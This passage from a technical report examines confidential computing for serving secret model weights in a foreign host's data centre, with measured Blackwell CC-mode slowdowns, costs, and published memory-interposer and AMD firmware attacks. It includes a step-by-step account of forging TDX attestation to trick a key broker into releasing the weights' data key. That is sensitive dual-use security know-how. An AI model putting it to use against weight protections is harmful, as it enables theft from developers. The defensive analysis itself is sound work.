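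Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE also ran the key exchange on real machines, with one run on an NVIDIA H100 and others on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. These runs are better evidence that the protocol can work with genuine attestation. They don't show that it would work in the example, which requires eight Blackwell GPUs in one CVM and protection from a host that may be hostile for years.

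Commercial products have gone further in serving real models, though usually for a different purpose. On 16 September 2026, Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, its service for running a dedicated copy of its models. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes the service as keeping customers' prompts secret from both Cohere and the cloud company. Cohere registers the approved hardware and software measurements with Intel Trust Authority, which checks each CVM against them when the CVM starts. Cohere also plans to publish the full serving software so that auditors can look for code that logs or exports data.

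Cohere's Manoj Govindassamy said that every response comes with an attestation report, but Kerner still found it unclear whether verification happens once at start-up or again for every request. The difference affects how recent a customer's assurance is. In a system that also released the model's decryption key only after verification, a failed check would block either the next start-up or the next response, depending on when verification happens.

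Dell and the AI developer SpaceXAI have an arrangement closer to the one considered here. According to NVIDIA, they use confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs to protect SpaceXAI's weights on customers' premises. The voice-AI company Deepgram does the same with Fortanix for customers in regulated industries. These deployments show that developers will place secret weights in other companies' buildings. However, a developer can usually sue a business customer that steals its weights, and it may not have that remedy against a foreign state.

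### Confidential Bare Metal

With NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal, the provider's operating system runs directly on a dedicated server instead of in a virtual machine. NVIDIA says the provider verifies the environment itself. Sina lists the protections as hardware isolation, cryptographic attestation and access control.

A CVM needs protection from the hypervisor because the two share a processor. On a dedicated server with no hypervisor, the host has no program running beneath the provider's operating system. The host could still try to change the software before start-up, use the management controller, or attach equipment to the memory and the links between chips. The provider therefore needs proof of which software started, and protection for data that passes through exposed parts of the machine.

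A similar service from the cloud company Lambda shows how the proof can work. Lambda rents out servers without a hypervisor and lets customers use the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM) to attest the software. In the usual method, each program in the start-up sequence computes the hash of the next one before running it. The TPM combines that hash with the value it already holds:

new value = H(old value ∥ hash of the next program)

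Software can add to this value but can't set it to a chosen number. If the host replaced the operating system, the final value would differ from the approved one. The TPM signs the value together with a nonce, and a broker could check the signed value instead of a CVM's launch measurement. The rest of the key-release protocol could stay the same.

While the model loads, readable weights pass through main memory, which a TPM doesn't encrypt. Many Intel and AMD processors can encrypt all of this memory with a key created at start-up, without using a virtual machine. NVIDIA doesn't say on its product page whether Confidential Bare Metal requires this feature or which component signs the software measurements. A provider would need to know both to judge whether a probe on the memory modules would reveal its weights.

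Sina reports that NVIDIA extended confidential computing at the same time to the Grace Blackwell NVL72, a rack that uses NVIDIA's own Grace processors. Those processors have neither Intel's TDX nor AMD's SEV-SNP, so protection on these racks must come from something else. Presumably the GPUs' firewalls can still block access from the rest of the machine, and the driver in the provider's operating system opens the encrypted sessions.

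Cohere plans to add Confidential Bare Metal to Model Vault, which now uses confidential virtual machines. Google Cloud is extending support to its machines with GB300 NVL72 racks, and server makers including Dell, Cisco and Lenovo will offer certified systems. The available descriptions involve cloud companies and businesses, and none includes a government as a potentially hostile host.

Without a hypervisor, a host state also loses one way to contain the provider's software. That software would control the processor and disks directly, and the host's experts would have to inspect a whole operating system. The host could still restrict the software from outside. Lambda, for example, keeps control of the management controller and uses network cards with their own processors, which the customer's operating system can't access. A host state with similar cards could block connections that might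 carry its users' prompts abroad, while allowing the server to reach the key broker.

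## Measured effects on speed and cost

CC mode barely slows the GPUs' calculations once they hold the decrypted weights, but it slows almost all communication between the CPU and the GPUs. How much throughput a server loses therefore depends on how often its software makes them communicate. Published losses for text generation on Blackwell range from about 1% to more than half of normal throughput. The low figures come from software adapted to CC mode, while the high ones come mostly from unadapted software.

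### Fast calculation, slow transfers

A GPU in CC mode multiplies the same unencrypted numbers on the same circuits as in ordinary mode. Yin and Wang multiplied large matrices on a B300 and reached 1,574 trillion operations per second in ordinary mode and 1,570 trillion in CC mode, or 99.8% of normal speed. To check whether small delays built up, they also ran 96,000 multiplications in a row without involving the CPU, which took 7.03 seconds in ordinary mode and 7.04 in CC mode. In a test of the GPU's memory, CC mode reached 91% of normal speed. Yin and Wang describe this as "at parity", which is generous, although most of their B300 figures come from single runs and a 9% difference may not be reliable.

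Transfer speed from the processor to the GPU fell much further, from 55.5 to 11.3 GB per second. The slowdown comes from encrypting each block and copying it through a bounce buffer. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second and found that only about one processor core did the encryption for each GPU. One core could encrypt at most 13.9 GB per second. Spreading the work over 16 threads cut the rate to 5.4 GB per second. They concluded that only adding GPUs would raise the total.

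That conclusion is too pessimistic because Asad and Grunseid used a single CUDA context (a program's session with the GPU). Yin and Wang ran several processes at once, each with its own context, and moved 34.2 GB per second to one B300.

CC mode also reverses the standard advice to "pin" data, which means fixing it in place in main memory so that the GPU can fetch it directly. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured 55.7 GB per second for pinned data on a B300 in ordinary mode and 19.2 for unpinned data. In CC mode, pinned data moved at only 4 to 11 GB per second, slower than unpinned data at 15.

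These rates matter most when a model loads. During text generation, only a few kilobytes per token cross the link, and the slowdown comes from the number of crossings, each of which adds a fixed delay.

### Small delays in every step

To generate a token, the processor tells the GPU to run a series of small programs called kernels, typically several for each layer of the model. Asad and Grunseid found that launching one kernel on a single B200 took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in CC mode. When the GPU belonged to a protected group of eight, a launch took about 31 microseconds. Verma and Drean found that launch overhead also doubled between one GPU and several on the B300, but not on Hopper. They couldn't explain the increase, though most of the delay came from setting up the encryption rather than from the encryption itself.

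Programmers can avoid most of these launches with a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of kernels that the processor starts with a single command. Asad and Grunseid tested the effect with an artificial model, without serving software. The model had 36 layers with five matrix multiplications each and one more at the end, making 181 launches per step.

| Method | Ordinary mode | CC mode | Added time |
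|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate launches | 2.64 ms | 6.36 ms | 3.71 ms |
| One CUDA graph | 2.50 ms | 2.59 ms | 0.09 ms |

The graph removed nearly all of the penalty. At 12 microseconds each, 181 separate launches should add about 2.2 milliseconds, but in the test they added 3.7, or about 20 microseconds per launch. Asad and Grunseid call 12 microseconds a floor, but they don't explain the extra 1.5 milliseconds. The figure of 31 microseconds doesn't explain it either, because it applies to a group of eight GPUs and this test used one.

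Lost overlap could explain part of the gap. In ordinary mode, the processor prepares the next launch while the GPU is still calculating, so launches add almost nothing to the step. If the GPU sat idle during every launch in CC mode, the step would take 2.50 + 181 × 0.0157 = 5.34 milliseconds, still a millisecond short of the measured time. Launching a real matrix multiplication may also take longer than launching the minimal kernel used in the timing test.

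The rule fits better for vLLM, a widely used inference engine (the software that schedules users' requests and runs the model). With eight requests at once on one B200, output fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second, so each step took 2.28 milliseconds longer. At 12 microseconds per launch, that is 190 launches, close to the 185 that the paper attributes to vLLM, which splits its CUDA graph at every layer. The rule is good enough for a rough estimate, but one close match and one large miss don't support the paper's claim that it predicts the penalty "to the submission".

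Launches also can't fully explain the slowdown at higher loads. When Yin and Wang ran vLLM on a B300 with 128 requests at once, confidential computing raised the time per token from 21.5 to 30.2 milliseconds. At 12 microseconds each, 185 launches would account for only a quarter of the increase. Yin and Wang traced the slowdown to six small copies from the processor to the GPU in each step. The time for each copy rose from about 0.03 to 1.39 milliseconds, which together would add about 8.1 of the 8.7 milliseconds.

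Making the copies more efficient barely helped, because the main problem was how vLLM scheduled them. By default, vLLM prepares the next step while it is still copying the last tokens back from the GPU. These transfers overlap in ordinary mode, but in CC mode they queue behind one another, and the program has to wait for copies that should run in the background. When Yin and Wang turned off the overlapping with one command-line setting, output rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 in ordinary mode. On the older H200, the same setting made almost no difference.

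A better fix keeps the overlap by moving the blocked copy to a separate thread, so the main program can continue to the next step. Yin and Wang wrote a version for vLLM in about 30 lines, which reduced the loss to 8.3% with 512 simultaneous requests. They measured this in a single series of tests and lost access to the B300 before they could repeat it. Asad and Grunseid tested the same idea in SGLang, another inference engine. On one B200 running an 8-billion-parameter model, the released version of SGLang produced 34% to 39% less output in CC mode. With the patch and a 72-billion-parameter model, the loss was under 1% at every load they tried. The larger model would have hidden some of the delay even without the patch, but they also report that the patch cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as in ordinary mode.

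### Why the published losses differ

Asad and Grunseid's tests are the closest to the example server, since they used eight B200s in one machine. Each test compared two runs with the same GPUs, disks and model files, differing only in the GPUs' CC setting and whether the virtual machine was confidential. They restarted the machine between runs, after an early test without a restart showed a 16% loss for a workload that really lost 2%.

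The main model tested was MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model that has 229 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion for each token. With 32 requests at once, prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048, confidential computing reduced its output speed by 1.5% on four GPUs. On eight GPUs, the loss was 2.8% in one session and 3.6% in another. Each of these figures compares medians of five runs, which are more reliable than single runs. Two single runs with the same settings on eight GPUs gave losses of 1.1% and 4.8%.

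The loss depended heavily on the length of the answers. When Asad and Grunseid shortened them to 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs rose to 14.4%. Encryption slows data exchange between GPUs, and the GPUs exchange much more data while reading the prompt than while generating each later token. A long answer spreads the delay from reading the prompt over more tokens. A ministry that used the model to sort letters into categories would therefore see a larger loss than one that used it to draft reports.

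The tests also covered Qwen3.5-397B, which is almost exactly the size of the example model. With answers of only 256 tokens, it lost 11.1% on prompts of about 4,000 tokens and 1.9% on prompts of about 32,000.

NVIDIA ran the same model on a B300 server with 1,024-token answers, and advertises up to 98% of normal performance. Its table covers 14 combinations of load and prompt length, with losses between 1.0% and 7.5% and an average of 3.9%. Only two of the 14 reached 98%. NVIDIA used a version of SGLang with its latest patches, and ran the baseline without SGLang's symmetric-memory option, which can speed up exchanges between GPUs. If operators of ordinary servers would normally turn that option on, the comparison understates how much performance they would lose.

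Other teams found much larger losses on the same generation of chips. Yin and Wang's B300 tests with vLLM showed losses from 13.0% to 27.6%, with mixture-of-experts models at the upper end. One test showed a loss of only 1.1%, but it capped the load at about 1.2 requests per second, so the server had spare time to absorb the delays. That result is weak evidence of how many users a server can support.

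Verma and Drean compared inference engines and found that confidential computing (CC) mode increased the delay between tokens by as little as 1% with an engine NVIDIA had adapted for it, about 30% with vLLM under heavy load, and more than 100% with vLLM under light load. On Kimi K2.6, a model split across eight B300s, vLLM kept 46% of its normal output when serving one request and 68% when serving 128. Most of these figures come from one run per setting.

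*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two smaller models on a single H100 rented from Google. Their output was 15.0% and 17.5% lower in confidential mode than at normal speed. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the lost output by the slower, confidential speed. It does not include the low-level profiling needed to identify the cause.

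| Test | GPUs | Software | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, long answers | 4 B200s | Patched SGLang | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, long answers | 8 B200s | Patched SGLang | About 3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Patched SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Not identified | 15.0–17.5% |
| Yin and Wang, heavy load | 1 B300 | vLLM | 13.0–27.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Unpatched SGLang | 34–39% |
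| Verma and Drean, 128 requests | 8 B300s | vLLM | 32% |
| Verma and Drean, 1 request | 8 B300s | vLLM | 54% |

Most of the disagreement between measurements comes from software. The patched engines lost less than 10% of their speed on all but the shortest answers, while the unpatched ones usually lost more than 10%. Load explains much of the rest, because confidential computing adds roughly the same delay to each step whether the step produces one token or a token for each of 128 users. A busy national service would therefore lose a smaller share of its speed than an isolated server for a few dozen officials. The isolated server would probably have spare capacity, though, so its users would mainly notice slower answers.

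Some techniques that speed up ordinary servers also work badly in CC mode. In speculative decoding, the server guesses several tokens ahead and has the main model check them together, which adds exchanges between the processor and the GPU. Verma and Drean found that speculative decoding raised the overhead on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%.

Nearly all of these authors have a commercial interest in the subject. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential AI, Yin and Wang for Phala, and Verma and Drean for Tinfoil. All three companies sell confidential computing, and NVIDIA sells the chips. Phala's study found losses of 13% and more, but the company announced it under the title *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). The companies did publish unflattering numbers, but a company paid to tune confidential servers also benefits from showing a large loss before tuning and a small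 one afterwards. Wang and colleagues, who work for Mozilla and Anonym, tested a rented cloud machine, and their results fell in the middle of the range.

Older figures are a poor guide to current hardware. *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reported average overheads below 9%, and almost none for the largest model tested, which produced only 2.5 tokens per second on an H100. At that speed, a few extra milliseconds per step would be negligible. Faster GPUs spend less time calculating, but the transfers take as long as before, so the same delay becomes a larger share of each step. Yin and Wang found that one vLLM workload lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell GPU, and about 26% on a B300.

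### Traffic between GPUs and the reported 61% loss

On Blackwell, NVLink encryption slows large transfers only moderately. Asad and Grunseid measured a drop of 11% to 18% in the speed of direct copies between four B200s. For all-reduce, an operation in which the GPUs add up their partial results, they report a drop of about 10%, but the drop calculated from their figures of 185 and 156 GB per second is 16%.

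Confidential computing slows small messages more than large ones. A short write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds with it on and 3.7 with it off. Verma and Drean found a fixed delay of 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper. Hopper doesn't encrypt NVLink, so encryption can't be the main cause of this delay. Verma and Drean attribute it to the GPU's closed firmware, which operators cannot change.

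Splitting a model across more GPUs requires more of these exchanges, which strengthens the case for running two four-GPU copies on the example server instead of one copy on all eight. In Asad and Grunseid's tests of MiniMax-M2.7 in CC mode, four GPUs produced about 96% as much output as eight, so two four-GPU copies would produce nearly twice as much as one eight-GPU copy. A model that used more of its parameters for each token would gain more from the extra GPUs.

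CC mode on Blackwell also disables multicast, which on an ordinary server lets the NVSwitch chips add up the GPUs' partial results and send the total to every GPU. In CC mode, the switches are outside the protected boundary and handle only encrypted data, so the GPUs must exchange their partial results and add them up themselves.

gentic.news' *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported* blames the missing multicast for a 61% loss on Qwen3.5-397B, running on SGLang. The article, which carries an "AI-Generated" label, credits a GitHub ticket from the cloud company Verda, which the research firm SemiAnalysis had publicised. It gives neither the number of GPUs, the load nor the version of SGLang, and it doesn't specify whether the 61% refers to output or delay. Without the ticket's own details, the figure is a lead and not a measurement to plan with.

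The 61% loss appears to have had a software fix, although the article also calls the problem a permanent design choice that no patch can fix, which is true of multicast itself. Verma and Drean describe how SGLang required multicast for a kernel that combines several operations, and fell back to slower separate operations when multicast was missing. NVIDIA's patch lets the combined kernel use ordinary shared GPU memory instead. With that patch installed, the same model on the same engine lost at most 7.5% in NVIDIA's tests. Verda itself now advertises "up to 99% of full speed" on servers with several B300s or B200s, but gives no test details. None of these sources states that the patch resolved Verda's ticket.

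Training involves more traffic between GPUs than text generation does, and confidential computing slows it more. Asad and Grunseid report losses of 10% to 13% on eight B200s, but that range excludes their test with 8-bit numbers, in which each training step took 24% longer. Verma and Drean measured losses of 18% to 32% on eight-GPU servers. The larger losses came from LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, so the GPUs do less calculation over which to spread the delays. These losses would affect a host state that adapted the model to its own language with the provider's permission, but not one that only used the finished model.

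### Loading the weights

The example server has to load 50 GB onto each of its eight GPUs. At 10 GB per second per GPU, this takes 5 seconds if all eight load at once, or 40 seconds if the whole 400 GB goes through one path at that rate. Elsewhere in their paper, Asad and Grunseid give a rate of 3.5 GB per second, which would raise these times to 14 seconds and just under two minutes.

Other stages could easily take longer than the transfer to the GPUs. Reading the file from disk at 10 GB per second takes 40 seconds. The CVM must also decrypt the file with the provider's key, which would take one core 29 seconds at 13.9 GB per second. Several cores could share this work because the file is in pieces.

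A poorly designed loader can waste far more time than any of this. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, a model of about 63 GB, onto one B300 in CC mode:

| Loading method | Time |
|---|---|
| vLLM's default loader | 287 seconds |
| The same loader with eight threads | 57 seconds |
| A faster public loader | 36 seconds |
| Eight CUDA contexts working in parallel | 20 seconds |
| The same, with the contexts created in advance | 8.4 seconds |

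All five times were measured in CC mode, so the 34-fold improvement comes from a better loader and does not show how much protection slows loading. The best time excludes about 9 seconds for creating and closing the eight contexts, which the last method does outside the measured period. After an unexpected restart, a fairer figure is between 8 and 20 seconds.

Loading 400 GB of weights would take half an hour at the default loader's rate, but 53 seconds at the best rate, even through a single GPU. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long a CVM takes to start or to pass attestation, so the total restart time is unknown. With a good loader, transferring the weights should take only about a minute of it.

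Conversation caches raise the same problem while the model is running. If the server moves a user's cache to main memory, it has to bring the cache back over the slow link before answering. In one B300 test, this raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Turning off vLLM's overlapping reduced the wait to 413 milliseconds. The example server can avoid many of these transfers by keeping the caches of active conversations in the 1,064 GB of GPU memory that the weights leave free.

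### Extra servers for a national service

Suppose a country needs 1,000 ordinary eight-GPU servers to meet its daily peak demand. If CC mode reduces each server's output by a fraction f, the country needs 1,000 / (1 − f) servers. A 30% loss requires 43% more servers, because the additional servers are slower too.

Verda's *Confidential compute for sensitive AI workloads* lists B200s at $9.32 per GPU per hour, or about $653,000 a year for a server of eight. At that price:

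| Loss of output | Servers needed | Extra servers | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,031 | 31 | $20 million |
| 15% | 1,177 | 177 | $116 million |
| 30% | 1,429 | 429 | $280 million |

A government that bought its servers or signed a long contract would probably pay less, but the ratios would stay the same. Tuning the system would save about $260 million a year here, enough to pay for a large team of engineers. Those engineers would need the provider's cooperation because the key broker accepts only approved software.

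Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as a share of the slower speed, so these figures are also the extra capacity a planner needs. They recommend reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity for similar H100 systems and then testing with real traffic. In CC mode, their larger model's throughput stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests, when it completed 0.84 requests per second. The ordinary server kept improving up to 40 simultaneous requests, when it completed 1.01 per second. A planner who tested only at low load could miss this difference and buy too few machines.

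Operators can also make up lost output by serving more users on each machine. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, eight B200s in CC mode produced 2,449 tokens per second for 32 requests and 5,717 for 128. Each user's share fell from about 77 to 45 tokens per second, which is still faster than most people read. If a service's users can accept that speed, the number of requests per server affects cost far more than a 3% loss.

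An untuned system also costs more in electricity. Asad and Grunseid write that CC mode doesn't increase power draw, and in the unpatched SGLang test the GPU's consumption fell from 687 to 543 watts because it spent more time waiting. But output fell by a larger percentage than power, so each token took about 29% more energy, before counting the processors and cooling of the additional servers.

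## How a host could still obtain the weights

A host state has less to lose from taking apart a server to steal the weights than a commercial cloud company, which would lose much of its business if anyone found out it had done this to a customer. The state owns the building or governs the company that does, and it can keep a server in a laboratory for months. It can also restart the example server as often as it likes, and each restart sends the decryption key and the weights through the hardware again.

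The host already has the encrypted file on its disks, so it needs to obtain only the 256-bit data key rather than capture 400 GB. It could steal the key directly or trick the key broker into sending it to the wrong machine. Most of the attacks published since 2025 would help with one or the other.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published an attack on the memory encryption of current Intel and AMD servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al.) describes an interposer that sits between a memory module and the motherboard and records the encrypted traffic. The researchers built it for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker must also control the server's operating system, as a host state would.

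The attack works because the memory encryption is deterministic. If K is the memory key, a block of data P stored at address a always becomes the same ciphertext:

C = E(K, a, P)

An observer who can't decrypt a ciphertext can still see when it repeats. If the plaintext can take only a few values, the observer can learn which ciphertext stands for which value. Chuang and colleagues did this while a program was signing a message, and recovered its private signing key. One signing operation was enough to leak an Intel attestation key.

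The method is much better at finding keys than at reading weights. A 16-byte block of the example model holds 16 weights and has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so nobody could build a useful dictionary of them.

| Target | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX on fifth-generation Xeon processors | The key that certifies a machine's attestation keys |
| AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 processors | Private signing keys from a program inside a CVM |
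| BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum blockchain that uses TDX | Configuration secrets, and a way to trade ahead of users undetected |
| Secret, a blockchain for private contracts that uses SGX | The master key of the whole network |
| dstack, Phala's software for confidential containers | NVIDIA attestation for programs running with no protection |

The Intel result is the most serious. The machines had every current security update, and Intel's attestation system gave them its fully trusted status, "UpToDate". With the stolen key, the researchers could certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report.

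On AMD hardware, the researchers obtained keys that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, was using inside the CVM, but not the equivalent AMD key. The result still matters for key release, because the private key that opens the broker's message is also in the CVM's memory. AMD had added a feature called ciphertext hiding, which keeps a malicious hypervisor from seeing a CVM's encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop someone from listening to the memory bus.

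For the NVIDIA test, Chuang and colleagues presented a valid GPU attestation from a different computer as if it were their own. They then ran a programming notebook and a language model's chat interface, both without hardware protection, and both passed NVIDIA's checks. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* quotes their explanation that confidential virtual machines are the "trust anchor" for GPU confidential computing, so breaking the processor's attestation breaks the GPU's too. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

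### How one stolen processor key releases the weights

Suppose the host state has extracted such a key from an Intel processor that the broker accepts. It creates a new key pair on an ordinary computer and asks the broker for a nonce. It then writes a TDX report containing the approved measurement of the provider's image and a hash of the nonce and the new public key, and signs the report with the extracted key. For the GPU evidence, it sends the nonce to the eight real B200s in the example server, which each return a genuine report.

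Every condition in the broker's policy now appears to hold. The GPUs are on the shipping list, CC mode is on and the firmware is current. The broker encrypts the data key with the host's public key. The host recovers the data key and can use it to decrypt all 400 GB on any computer.

The GPU's protections can't prevent this, because the weights never reach the GPU. The measured software in the CVM usually guards against mismatched reports by checking the GPUs itself. But the provider's only evidence that this software is running is the processor's report, which the host has forged.

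Chuang and colleagues could sign false reports for any processor, so if the policy accepts every genuine Intel chip of a given generation, the host could steal the key from a machine it bought elsewhere and leave the provider's server untouched. Revoking the key later would prevent another release but wouldn't recover the weights.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and DDRop

Two similar attacks had appeared a few weeks before TEE.fail. WireTap, from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, also records memory traffic. It extracted a machine's SGX attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, changes the signals between the processor and the memory, giving the attacker access to memory that should be protected. The WireTap researchers, quoted in The Hacker News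 (2025), describe the two attacks as complementary, with WireTap mainly breaking confidentiality and Battering RAM mostly breaking integrity.

WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on DDR4 memory, which servers with current processors don't use. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that those two attacks affect only third-generation Xeon machines, while TEE.fail affects the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6. A release policy that accepted only newer processors would therefore block WireTap and Battering RAM but not TEE.fail.

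An active attack on DDR5 followed in September 2026. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) describe an interposer they built that drops selected writes to memory. The processor then reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly. Memory encryption on these servers doesn't guarantee freshness, so the processor can't tell whether a value is the latest one written.

| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Cost | Main result |
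|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Alters signals | Under €50 | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 | SGX and TDX attestation keys, and keys from an AMD CVM |
| DDRop | DDR5 | Discards writes | $159 | Control of a TDX virtual machine, and forged TDX measurements |

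All four attacks need access to the server's motherboard. DDRop needs one visit of a few minutes, and the attacker does the rest in software. Its interposer also runs at the memory's full speed, whereas TEE.fail has to slow the memory down, which makes the attack easier to notice. De Meulemeester and colleagues have published the board designs and firmware, so a state laboratory wouldn't have to repeat their research.

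On TDX, the researchers switched another user's CVM into debug mode, copied its memory in plaintext and restored the original settings, so the victim kept running and its attestation didn't change. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working. Doing this to the example server while it was loading would expose the data key. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the researchers could carry out the attack only in TDX's default mode, logical integrity. An optional mode, cryptographic integrity, adds a stronger check on memory.

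The optional mode wouldn't protect the weights, though. De Meulemeester and colleagues also started their own virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement with that of a trusted program, which worked in both modes. The processor then signed a valid report for a machine with a back door. A host state could present that report to the broker and receive the data key without touching the CVM that runs the model.

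### Attacks on AMD servers that need no physical access

Attacks using only software have also repeatedly broken AMD's protection. They require control of the hypervisor, and in some cases the start-up firmware (BIOS) too. A host state would control both.

| Attack | What a malicious host gains |
|---|---|
| StackWarp | The ability to run its own code inside a CVM |
| Fabricked | Full access to a CVM's memory, and forged attestation reports |
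| Staleus | Full access to the memory of a CVM that has passed attestation |
| Mior | Full access to a CVM's memory, and forged attestation reports |
| Skyfall | Some of the data a CVM leaves in the processor's cache |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse | Forged reports for any firmware version, on one processor generation |

The Fabricked, Staleus and Mior attacks interfere with the connections between AMD's main processor, its security processor and the memory. Fabricked, which a team at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, does this before the protections have finished starting. Tom's Hardware reports that it worked every time. *Third Interconnect Attack to Break AMD SEV-SNP* describes how Staleus gives the security processor an outdated view of memory, which lets the host forge the records that control a CVM. XCA's *Mior* (2026) reports that the Mior attack makes the security processor write its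 protection tables to a device the attacker controls instead of to memory. The start-up checks succeed even though the real tables are never set up.

*SKYFALL* exploits the way AMD processors guess where data is in the cache, a small store of recently used values. StackWarp manipulates the part of a CVM's memory that tracks which instruction to return to. CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026) reports that the attack affects Zen 1 through Zen 5 processors. AMD rated StackWarp low severity and told SecurityWeek that server patches had been available since July 2025.

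AMD can fix most of these flaws with updates, but the updates take time to reach servers. Mior and Skyfall became public in the second week of November 2026. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* lists AMD updates for both dated 12 August, but AMD planned to send server makers the accompanying platform firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior, and the makers then had to pass it on. A server in the host state could therefore still be exposed to Mior weeks after the details of the flaw became public.

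The host could also refuse to install a fix. AMD's answer is to give every firmware version its own attestation key, so that old firmware can't pass for new. The chip starts with a secret root seed R and hashes it repeatedly. For version v, the firmware gets

S(v) = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(R)

where the exponent is the number of times the chip applies the hash function H. Firmware version 10 can compute the value for version 9 by hashing once more, but it can't get the value for version 11, because that would mean reversing the hash.

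Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the seed R from EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP. They used a flaw AMD had briefly mentioned in a 2021 bulletin to run their own code on the security processor, and could then extract R because AMD had protected the chip's fuses against reading but not properly against writing. Anyone who has R can compute the key for every firmware version, including ones AMD hasn't released yet. No update can replace R, because it is part of the chip.

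A provider can exclude Milan processors from its policy, and a new Blackwell server wouldn't contain one. But the flaw was exploitable for about five years before anyone outside AMD showed how, and a state could have found it earlier and kept it secret. Choosing Intel would avoid this group of attacks, but TEE.fail and DDRop do the most damage on Intel machines.

### The vendors' reply

Intel and AMD do not dispute the physical attacks, but both consider them out of scope. Intel's announcement says that TEE.fail doesn't change its earlier position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company "does not plan to provide mitigations" because such attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update could change the memory encryption of processors already sold.

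The companies are being consistent, since their documents excluded these attacks before anyone had carried them out so cheaply. Users also benefit somewhat from a design that stops malicious software but not physical attacks. But Schneier (2025) argues in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against", because their purpose is to separate the party that runs the chip from the party that controls the data.

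For shared weights, Schneier's argument is stronger. The processor vendors advise customers to choose an operator they trust, but the provider in this arrangement uses the technology because it doesn't trust the operator. NVIDIA's goal of stopping interposers on the memory bus depends on Intel and AMD, and neither accepts responsibility for stopping them.

### Possible safeguards at the site

Several safeguards could make up for what the chips lack, and the easiest to add is a list of approved processors. Chuang and colleagues recommend letting users name the individual chips they trust and refuse all others, and several blockchain projects have begun to do this. The broker would then reject a report signed with a key from a machine that the host bought elsewhere. The host would have to attack one of the provider's listed servers, and a leaked key would identify a particular machine, but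 the host would still have those servers in its own building.

Location checks help even less, because they could not detect an interposer in a server that is where it should be. They could catch a different attack, in which a connection is diverted from a verified server to a compromised one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that such an attack is possible. The researchers tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented it. Affected systems include WhatsApp's Private Processing. SC Media attributes the flaw to a protocol that checks a server's software but not its location.

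Occasional inspections would miss most attacks too. Installing DDRop takes minutes, so a host inspected every 30 days would have ample time to do it between visits. KU Leuven says that Battering RAM can leave no trace, and lists data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as ways an attacker could get access. People the provider trusted, or a team from a third country that both governments accepted, would have to stay beside the servers at all times.

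Such guards couldn't hold off the host's police, but they could cut the power, which would wipe the readable weights and the keys in memory. The processor's attestation key would survive, since it comes from secrets in the chip, so the broker would also have to stop accepting those processors immediately. If the server had a sealed data key that it could open without the broker, rejecting the processors wouldn't help, because the host could restart the machine in its laboratory as many times as it needed.

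Tamper evidence, such as a seal or a sensor in the case, has a similar limit. The provider can learn from a broken seal that someone may have copied the weights, but can't undo the copying. Rob Stubbs, in a comment on Schneier's post, suggests that stopping physical attacks would need the anti-tamper mechanisms of hardware security modules, which erase their secrets when someone opens them. For the example server, the enclosure would have to cover the processors and every memory module, and work with the power off. Otherwise the host could fit an interposer before the CVM had received any secrets to erase. Staff could also no longer replace a faulty memory module on site.

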